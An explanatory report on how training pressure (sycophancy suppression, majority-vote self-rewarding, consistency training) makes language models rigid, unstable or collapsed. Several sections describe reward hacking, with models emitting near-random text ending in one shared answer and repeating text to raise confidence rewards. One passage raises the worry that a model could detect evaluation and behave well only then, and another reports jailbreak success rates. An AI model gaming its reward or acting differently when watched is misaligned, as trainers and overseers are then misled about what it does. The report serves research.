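# Rigidity, instability and rationalisation in AI systems under optimisation pressure

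## The question and the terms it needs

A language model learns from a large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Its developers then train it further towards something they can score, such as correct answers, replies that people rate highly, or replies that agree with one another. Optimisation pressure is how far this training pushes a system towards whatever its objective scores highly. As a side effect, a heavily trained model might keep an answer it should change, or change one for no good reason. Training might also become unstable, and a model that writes out its reasoning might produce reasoning that justifies an answer it already had. Researchers have tested for these problems mostly in language models, often small ones with public weights, and much of the work is still in preprint.

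Sycophancy means putting agreement with a user's stated view ahead of accuracy. For example, a model answers a factual question correctly, the user replies that the answer looks wrong, and the model retracts it. An obvious fix is to train the model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried this by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply kept a correct answer under pushback. On EX-FEVER, a set of claims to verify, the trained model gave up correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often than before.

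They also tested the reverse situation, where the model starts out wrong and the next message contains a passage that supports the right answer. After training, the model corrected itself 53.7 points less often when the passage was given as a reference note, and 48.9 points less often when the user presented the same passage as their own view. So it held on to its answers even when they were wrong. The same recipe did not cause this damage on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things. There it cut unsupported retractions by 41.9 points and made corrections based on evidence about ten points more frequent.

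### Three things that go by the name of consistency

The repair was meant to produce consistency, but that word covers several different properties. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research and found no agreed definition, and some definitions that contradict each other. This report needs to distinguish three of these properties.

Agreement among samples means that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. Models usually draw their words at random from a probability distribution, so repeated attempts can differ. How much they differ depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model draws unlikely words. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can make a model look less consistent than it normally is.

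Invariance across equivalent prompts means that the answer stays the same when the wording changes but the question doesn't. Translation is one such change, and Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency by how far a model's distribution of responses shifts on a round trip through another language. A model can give the same answer every time it is sampled on one prompt and still lack invariance. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely next word, so repeated attempts should match, yet *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) cites earlier findings that its answers to two phrasings of one question can still differ. Testing for invariance also requires deciding which prompts are equivalent. A user's bare opinion is a cue, text that points to an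 answer without giving valid evidence for it, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes methods that train a model to respond to a prompt containing such text as it would to the clean one. A user's argument may contain valid evidence, so a prompt that includes one may not be equivalent to the clean one.

Coherence concerns how a model's statements, reasons and goals fit together. A model that affirms a claim should deny its negation. *Incoherent by Design?*, a 2026 study of moral self-consistency, puts three related moral questions to a model, translates the answers into statements of formal logic, and checks each pair for contradiction. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests coherence between a model's roles as author and critic. In one test, which some models fail, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the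 above" becomes correct, and then has to solve its own question.

None of these properties guarantees truth. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten frontier models and found that those with higher agreement between generation and evaluation also reproduced more of the clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. This association across models does not show what would happen if a single model were trained to be more consistent, but it is what we would expect if some models apply the same mistaken idea in both generation and evaluation.

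Discussing coherence among reasons and goals requires another ambiguous term, rationalisation. In ordinary speech, to rationalise is to defend a conclusion fixed in advance. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes deliberately training a model to do this in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The training prompts contain the answer and ask for plausible reasoning towards it. Motivated reasoning, which works towards a conclusion favoured in advance, is the same phenomenon described in terms of its cause. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) look for cases where a hint in the prompt moves the model to the hinted option and the chain of thought then argues for that option without mentioning the hint. Both definitions can apply whether or not the model wants anything.

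In decision theory, by contrast, to rationalise a set of choices is to find one ordering of the options, from best to worst, that accounts for all of them. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea has no such ordering, and at least one of those preferences would have to change before an ordering could fit. Training could change a model's choices so that they fit a single ordering, without the model writing any justification.

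### Eight samples

A model can be described as a policy, meaning that it assigns probabilities to possible outputs for each prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A policy gradient is the direction to adjust the model's parameters to increase expected reward. In practice, the adjustment raises the probability of sampled outputs whose reward is above some baseline and lowers the probability of those below it, with larger changes for rewards further from the baseline.

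GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, takes its baseline from the other samples for the same prompt. Suppose a model attempts an arithmetic problem eight times. Five attempts end in 42, two in 36 and one in 40. Say 42 is right, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The mean reward is then 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484. In the form that *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) gives, each sample receives an advantage:

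advantage = (its reward − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation

That comes to +0.77 for each of the five and −1.29 for each of the other three. If 36 were right instead, the two samples that found it would get +1.73 each and the other six −0.58. A majority-vote reward, which rewards the answer that most of the model's own samples give, would give the five +0.77 whichever answer was right. If all eight samples get the same score, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that under coarse scoring rules, such a group contributes nothing to the update, however many of its samples were wrong.

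Two mechanisms discourage large changes to the model during training. Clipping removes the incentive to move a sample's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the model produced the sample. The other mechanism is a penalty on KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty exists largely because trainers can seldom express what they want as a number. They instead use a measurable score, called a proxy reward, and a model can engage in reward hacking by scoring well without doing what the designers wanted. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the KL penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, yet some recent training recipes omit it.

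We can see what the remaining measures detect by treating the shares among the eight samples as the policy's actual probabilities and letting training concentrate them.

| Samples ending in 42 / 36 / 40 | Entropy (bits) | KL from the start (bits) | pass@1 if 42 is right | pass@4 if 36 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 2 / 1 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 7 / 1 / 0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
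| 8 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0 |

Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the answers, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. KL divergence is the sum of p log₂ (p/q), where p is an answer's new probability and q its old one. Training software usually computes both over single word-pieces, but whole answers are easier to follow. The change from the top row to the middle row is sharpening, which concentrates probability on outputs the model already prefers. The bottom row shows collapse, where nearly all the probability is on one answer or a few.

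The last two columns use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each draw is correct with a known probability p, as the table supposes, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, so *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) estimates pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct, as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all incorrect. With five of eight correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/28, or 0.89. Substituting c/n for p in the first formula gives 0.86, and the paper shows that this method consistently underestimates pass@k. The paper's estimator assumes independent draws for the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out.

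Sharpening towards 42 improves pass@1 if 42 is right, but if 36 is right, it removes the correct answer that a few more attempts would have found. Reporting only pass@1, on questions the model already mostly gets right, would show only the improvement.

### Rigid, brittle, unstable

Rigidity is failure to change behaviour when the evidence, the task or an instruction calls for a change. Counting how often a model changes its answer is not enough to measure rigidity, because only some changes are warranted. Ma and colleagues therefore report two rates: the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when met with disagreement but no evidence, and the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects when given evidence. A good model has a low first rate and a high second rate.

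It is hard to define when a correction is warranted, and studies use different standards. Ma and colleagues count a correction as warranted if it reaches the true answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, prefer to judge it by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes favours a false answer and the model can't check which answer is true. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, built a benchmark that requires the model to follow any passage supplied with the question. They deliberately make the conflicting passages false and score a model as stubborn if it keeps its original, correct answer. The benchmark clearly tests whether context has any influence, but it is a poor test of judgement.

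The two rates also have to be read together. In the experiments of Shapira and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that the user suggested 21% of the time, and its Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the suggestion pointed to the correct answer. A test of sycophancy alone would put Opus 5 well ahead, but it rarely adopted suggestions from either source, and the six-point difference shows that it did not distinguish much between a user's hunch and a textbook. Because these are finished products, the comparison cannot show which part of their training made the difference. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) offers a way to combine the rates using signal detection theory, which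 separates how well a system tells two situations apart from how ready it is to respond at all. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the measured trade-off still depends on how much the model may write before it answers.

Brittleness is the tendency to fail badly after a small or irrelevant change in input or conditions. Researchers can measure it by rewording a prompt or adding an irrelevant detail, then recording how many answers change or how far accuracy drops. The same model can be both rigid and brittle, since it can keep an answer despite a sound correction and still fail when a prompt is paraphrased.

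Instability is a property of the training process in which small disturbances grow and change the outcome. Researchers look for it by repeating runs from different random starting points and by tracking reward, entropy and KL divergence over time. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives an example from controlled experiments with small models trained from scratch, where reward was rare and came only at the end of an attempt. GRPO without its KL penalty collapsed, and its error rate rose as training went on.

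Some researchers use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts at the same question, rather than from a constant tendency. A model with no incoherence in this sense may still contradict itself from one question to the next.

### Consistency as an objective

Consistency training is any training that makes a model agree with itself across samples, prompts or internal states. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) write it as minimising the expected distance between what the model does with two variants of an input, and they stress that the formula includes no labelled correct answer. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for such training in *Position*. They observe that ordinary training scores each input-output pair separately, but many faults show up only when outputs are compared.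 For example, a sycophantic reply can look reasonable until someone compares it with the reply given to a user with the opposite opinion.

Their remedy is a function φ that scores a group of related inputs x and outputs y together. Training then tries to maximise its expected value:

E[ φ(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ) ], with each yᵢ drawn from the model's distribution for xᵢ

In the simplest version, φ is 0 if the group is consistent and −1 if not. A group is consistent if, whenever its inputs stand in a certain relation, its outputs stand in a matching one. For sycophancy, the inputs are questions that mean the same but reveal different user preferences, and the outputs must mean the same too. The matching relation can also require a change. A model that learns a new fact should then reject whatever contradicts it, and φ can penalise a failure to do so. Whether the objective demands rigidity therefore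 depends on which inputs its designer counts as equivalent. If the designer treats "the user thinks it is B" and "the user has a document showing it is B" as equivalent, φ penalises the correction that the EX-FEVER model stopped making.

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to impose φ. The first is to treat it as a hard constraint, which in practice means discarding inconsistent outputs when the model generates them. The second is to add it to the usual training objective as a weighted term. The third is to move the model towards the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint, most commonly by filtering the model's own outputs for consistency and training on what remains.

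The most practical argument for the framework is that checking whether two replies agree is much easier than writing a correct reply, so existing models can act as judges and generate the related prompts. Much of this needs no outside source of truth, which matters if developers are running out of fresh text to train on. The framework also extends to a model's descriptions of itself, so a model that predicts it would refuse a request should refuse it. A model whose behaviour matched its explanations would be easier to audit, which might justify some loss of raw accuracy in high-stakes work.

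The weakness follows from the same feature. In the example of eight samples, the answers to the arithmetic problem have probabilities of 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8, so two independent draws agree 47% of the time. If φ depends only on whether two attempts agree, its expected value is −0.53. Putting all the probability on 42 raises that value to 0, the maximum, but so does putting all of it on 40. Pres and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and give the example of a model that becomes so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They conclude that consistency training needs to be combined with either an objective that rewards helpful, specific replies or a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

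They also address conceptual objections. If human ratings define φ, the training inherits the problem of reward hacking, and people are easily taken in by plausible explanations. Training for very broad consistency might also encourage the model to form a compact internal representation of what it is and how people treat it, which could help it detect when it is being evaluated and behave well only then. They answer that a model trained to describe itself accurately should be easier to oversee. That seems right if the descriptions are accurate. They concede, though, that consistent behaviour and explanations do not guarantee honesty, and they do not ask for perfectly consistent models.

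They claim least about rigidity. They write that it is an open empirical question when consistency makes a model more robust and when it causes "harmful rigidity". Ma and colleagues' experiments bear on this question, although they used preference pairs and no explicit φ. Ma and colleagues trained some models only to resist pressure and others on both resistance and evidence-based correction. On EX-FEVER, the combined training kept most of Llama-3.1-8B's gain in resistance, 26.4 points, and eliminated the loss of correction. However, the two abilities failed to improve together in seven of the sixteen combinations of four small models and four datasets.

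## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The simplest way to train a model for agreement among samples is with a majority-vote reward. It needs questions but no answer key, so developers can use it on problems nobody has solved, or on a benchmark's own questions. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, did the latter and called the method test-time reinforcement learning. Each round has four steps:

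1. Sample 64 responses to each question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answers and treat the most common one as the label, whether or not it is right.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if not.
4. Update the model with GRPO, then start again with the changed model, whose votes supply the new labels.

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the competition problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others. On average, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote of the original model. A model that had only learned to reproduce the original majority answers could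 at best have matched their accuracy, so the repeated rounds must have improved it further.

### The push on one problem

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out what this reward does to a single question with two possible answers, A and B. The model gives A with probability p, which depends on one adjustable score z through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the plainest policy gradient method, a rewarded A pushes z up by 1 − p, a rewarded B pushes it down by p, and an unrewarded sample has no effect. With three samples per update, there are four cases:

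| Samples | Probability | Average push on z |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | p³ | 1 − p |
| Two A, one B | 3p²(1 − p) | ⅔(1 − p) |
| One A, two B | 3p(1 − p)² | −⅔p |
| Three B | (1 − p)³ | −p |

Multiplying each push by its probability and adding the results gives the expected push. The two middle rows cancel, leaving p³(1 − p) − p(1 − p)³, which simplifies to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose A is correct. At p = 0.6, F is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.048, so training makes the model more accurate. At p = 0.4, F is −0.048, so training makes the model less likely to give the correct answer. The push away from A grows until p is about 0.21, then shrinks towards zero as p falls further. Training therefore makes the correct answer rare and then has almost no effect on how often the model gives it. GRPO changes only the speed in this example, because with three samples its average push is √2 times as large.

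Taking more samples does not help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in a majority vote. The sample may not reflect the model's most probable answer, or that answer may be wrong. A larger sample reduces only the first error. If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.4, a larger vote makes the wrong label more likely: the correct answer wins 35% of the time with three samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65. Wang and colleagues add that, without outside information, a decisive wrong majority can look as reliable as a right one.

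### Rewards for certainty

Voting compares finished answers, but a trainer can also reward the model's confidence as it writes a single response. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of reward. In the formulas below, y is a response, πₜ is the model's distribution over possible word-pieces at position t, U gives every word-piece the same probability, and H is entropy.

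| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if y ends in the most common answer, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | the average over t of KL(U ‖ πₜ) |
| Low entropy | minus the average over t of H(πₜ) |

With a two-word vocabulary, moving from a 60/40 split to a 90/10 split raises self-certainty from 0.03 to 0.74 bits and the low-entropy reward from −0.97 to −0.47. None of the three formulas includes the correct answer, so each reward is useful only to the extent that agreement or confidence correlates with correctness.

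He and colleagues argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, and they give the main proof for majority voting. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. If the reward stays fixed, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). If m is the majority answer's probability, one fully optimised round changes it to

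m e^(1/β) / (m e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

This multiplies the majority's odds by e^(1/β). With β = 1, a wrong answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after one round and 0.92 after two, while the right answer's falls from 0.40 to 0.08. Their theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises every round. It concludes that m converges to 1, with 1 − m eventually shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. That rate applies to full optimisation in each round. Real training takes one small step per round, and a probability that rises at every step could still level off below 1.

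The reference policy in this derivation is also the model at the start of each round, so the penalty slows training but doesn't keep the model close to its original state. A penalty based on the original model would stop the example at 0.80, but with a very small β that limit is practically 1.

The experiments support the conclusion more directly. He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps. An earlier paper, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), states a similar result for majority voting, which also holds whether or not the most probable answer is correct.

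In another test, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for the average log-probability of its response. For 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or wrong while its confidence grew. Among the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Reward rises while accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for long enough to see accuracy fall. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 samples per question and tested it on three competition sets outside the training data. On two of their training sets, the peak results of majority-vote training matched those of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder training set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after roughly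 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with correct answers kept rising gradually.

The majority reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped just as accuracy collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. That behaviour earns the maximum reward because every sample agrees. Entropy over word-pieces can mislead as a warning sign here, because the text had become more varied while the final answers had become nearly identical. Concentrating the model's answers to each question on that question's majority answer would not by itself produce the same answer to every question. Ding attributes that further step to parameters that the questions share.

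He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early on, majority voting matched or beat training with correct answers on three benchmarks. Later, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports a sharp decline under majority voting in three Qwen models trained on a different mathematics dataset.

The failures differed across the five rewards that He and colleagues compared. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated most slowly. A reward equal to the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra word-piece multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Two rewards that average confidence over the response led to repetition, because a model can raise the average by repeating text whose continuation is almost certain. Majority voting avoids these particular shortcuts because it scores only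 the final answer.

They also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit and that better engineering only delays it. The evidence is strong for this model and dataset, but their comparison of models gave more mixed results. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from worked reasoning, gave rewards that matched the correct ones more than 80% of the time throughout its run.

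### When wrong votes do little harm

He and colleagues varied the size of the training set from 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, with 600 updates in every case. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. Across three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did. Training on 32 problems also moved the model about half as far from its starting point as training on 512, measured by KL divergence. He and colleagues suspect that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour.

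Shafayat and colleagues saw similar stability when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer for nearly every problem, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the updates stop once all samples for each question agree. A stream of new questions would keep pushing the model towards a shortcut that works on all of them.

Training can help even when most votes are wrong. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the training labels were correct, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition set had improved. In a smaller test, they trained on six problems one at a time. Most of the high-reward samples for each problem were wrong, but the model's answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Direct training had corrected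 the same two in the 25-problem experiment, so they may have been unusually easy.

Zuo and colleagues offer one explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". If the label is wrong but a sample gives a different wrong answer, that sample still receives the correct reward of 0. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the initial labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. However, when the label is wrong, only samples that match the wrong label receive a reward of 1, so training still reinforces the mistake.

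*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why such a push may do little damage. Each update adds up the gradients from many questions and applies the total to shared parameters. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when their errors push the parameters in the same direction. Unrelated errors largely cancel, while what the correct labels have in common adds up.

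To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from votes with those from correct answers using a cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way. On five models, after correction for sampling noise, it was 1 within the margin of error. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the cosine at about 1, but reversing the same share according to response length reduced it to 0.29. A self-certainty reward gave a cosine of 0.90, or 0.97 after they controlled for length, because it favours confident responses on every question. So a shared misconception should do more harm than a larger number of unrelated mistakes.

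They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority votes. After training, the majority was correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems it had originally got wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. It became wrong on only 4.4% of the problems it had originally got right. Training with correct answers raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training with votes raised it only to 77.2%. Across the nine steps they examined, the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The results explain the early gains well but cannot rule out a later collapse, because the runs ended long before the steps at which Shafayat and colleagues saw one.

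The early gains also depend heavily on the model. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so a gain on Qwen does not prove that the votes supplied useful information. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen models could learn from self-generated rewards in mathematics and science, where their earlier training was strong. Llama models quickly reached high training rewards but improved little on new problems. A small Llama model did learn from these rewards after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning, which suggests that the difference came from earlier training rather than the model family.

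### Collapse as a measurement

He and colleagues propose using the collapse to choose a model for ordinary reinforcement learning. They train each candidate with majority votes and record its "model collapse step", when fewer than 1% of its rewards agree with the correct ones. Seven models from three families collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer generally gained more from training with correct answers. The measure predicted those gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. It also used 5.6 times fewer tokens (the word-pieces a model generates) than full training runs on all seven models.

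Seven models from only three families are too few to establish a general rule. He and colleagues also list as an advantage that their method doesn't need correct answers. But their definition of the collapse step compares the majority reward with the true reward, so identifying that step requires at least some correct answers.

### Checks from outside the model

A small labelled set is enough to limit the damage. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO dataset with correct answers and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so stopping there kept most of the gain. They also took all the labels from the original model's votes, so the labels didn't change as the model did. This made training much more stable, with about the same performance. Fixed labels may have a drawback, however. Wilson and colleagues found that they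 were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered far less of the update that correct answers would have given.

Neither precaution identifies which of the model's popular answers are wrong, but a calculator or a program sometimes can. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next, and how checking with a tool can correct the label before training reinforces the error.

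He et al. think that such checks could avoid the limit on self-rewarding because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Writing a program that passes a set of tests may take many attempts, but running the tests is quick. A proof checker applies the same rules however confident the model becomes, so its results do not drift towards the answer the model already favours. The argument holds if the checker is independent of the model and tests what the trainers care about.

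Their own experiment provides only limited support. They trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 examples of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. They prompted each model to judge whether its own expressions were correct, and used those judgements as the reward. This worked much better than a reward for confidence, and accuracy on the puzzle kept improving. The judgements became less accurate at around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, then recovered and stayed above 50%, a low bar for a yes-or-no judgement. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model also learned with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

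## Training a model to ignore irrelevant hints

Majority voting rewards agreement among a model's answers to a single prompt. Consistency training can instead use two versions of a prompt, one clean and one with a cue added, and train the model to respond to the cued version as it would to the clean one. This is mainly meant to reduce sycophancy. Like voting, it doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers, because the target is the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods on the same data.

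### What each method matches

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the text that the model writes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give a simple example. The clean prompt asks "What is 2+2?" and offers (A) 5 and (B) 4. The cued prompt puts "I like answer A, but what do you think?" in front of the same question. Training on this pair has three steps:

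1. Give the clean prompt to the model as it was before training, and record its answer. Suppose it is B.
2. Give the model the cued prompt and read off the probability of B. Suppose the cue has lowered it from 0.9 to 0.4.
3. Change the parameters to make B more likely after the cued prompt. The loss is the negative logarithm of B's probability, so it would fall from 0.92 to 0.11 if the probability returned to 0.9.

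These steps are the same whether the cue is right or wrong. If the user had liked answer B, the target would still be B. If the model answers a clean question wrongly, its wrong answer becomes the target, and training pushes the model away from a user's correct suggestion.

Activation consistency training (ACT) trains a model so that its internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, match the original model's activations on the clean prompt when it reads the cued prompt. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations, averaged over layers and positions. Irpan and colleagues apply it only to the words that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position was unstable. They first tested the idea without training on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Copying the clean activations into the model while it read a cued prompt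 raised the rate at which it avoided a wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. ACT is meant to build the effect of that copying into the model's parameters.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduces attention consistency training (AttCT), which acts on a model's attention heads, the components that set how much each word-piece draws on the others. AttCT penalises a head if the cue changes how it spreads its attention over the words of the question.

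Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) matches only how often the model gives the cued answer. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, the model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it, and reinforcement learning gives each cued sample the reward

r = −(p − q)(y − p)

where p and q are the rates of the cued answer with and without the cue, and y is 1 if the sample gives that answer and 0 if not. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, a sample with the cued answer gets −0.16 and any other gets +0.24. Once the rates are equal, every reward is zero. If the model starts to avoid the cued answer, so that p falls below q, the signs reverse.

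### Fewer wrong suggestions accepted

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by adding a wrong suggestion from the user to each question. Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 48.9% of the time before training, 61.7% after BCT and 64.0% after ACT. Its accuracy on the unmodified questions was 61.0% before training and 61.6% after BCT, but ACT lowered it to 58.6%. Three other Gemma models avoided the suggested answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often after training, with no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, already avoided 86.0% of wrong suggestions, and BCT raised this to 89.2%.

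Irpan and colleagues also tried a more ordinary method, training on preference pairs that ranked the model's response to the clean prompt above its response to the cued one. This worked better than BCT and ACT on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, where it raised avoidance to 72.0%, but it lowered avoidance to 73.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT and ACT improved avoidance on all five models.

They also used BCT against jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, falling from 98.1% to 73.1% on one test. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of that drop to how they selected training settings, and they warn that models might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this problem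 because every suggestion in it was wrong.

### Correct cues lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions that required single-letter answers. Each training prompt began with a suggested answer, and the suggestions included correct ones. Before each planned experiment, they wrote down a prediction and how they would score it, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched the predictions. They wrote some predictions after seeing earlier results, and they say they cannot externally certify the timestamps.

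All four methods made the models less likely to follow the cue used in training. On questions that Gemma answered correctly without a cue, it switched to a wrong suggestion 49.0% of the time before training and between 9.1% (RMCT) and 25.7% (AttCT) of the time afterwards. Llama's rate fell from 55.5% to between 4.2% (RMCT) and 35.0% (BCT). Gupta and colleagues had predicted that every method would at least halve Gemma's rate. AttCT missed that target by less than the margin of error.

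They then took questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model adopted the suggestion. The starting rates vary because the set of questions differs slightly between methods.

| Model and method | Correct cue, before → after | Wrong cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
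| Gemma, BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 |
| Gemma, ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 |
| Llama, BCT | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Llama, ACT | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Llama, AttCT | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Llama, RMCT | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Gemma after RMCT came closest to being an exception, since it followed few cues of either kind but favoured correct ones by a larger ratio than before. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less often in every run, and that held on both models.

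The training data help to explain the result. Only 239 of the 1,213 training cues named the correct answer. Even on those 239 questions, the BCT target often contradicted the cue because it was the model's own mistaken answer. This happened on 144 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama.

### Does a bare hint deserve any weight?

Disregarding a bare hint can be a fault, because a suggestion from a reliable person is evidence even without an argument. Suppose a question has four options, the model gives the suggested one a probability of 0.2, and suggestions of this kind are right with probability r. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the suggested option by r and that of each other option by (1 − r)/3, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If r is 0.25, no better than a random pick, the suggested option stays at 0.2. If r is 0.5 it rises to 0.43, and if r is 0.8 it rises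 to 0.75.

In Gupta and colleagues' training set, r was about 0.2, so a model was nearly right to ignore the cues. The objection holds for the training data but not for users who have usually looked up the answer, and none of the four training objectives includes information about which kind of user the model will encounter.

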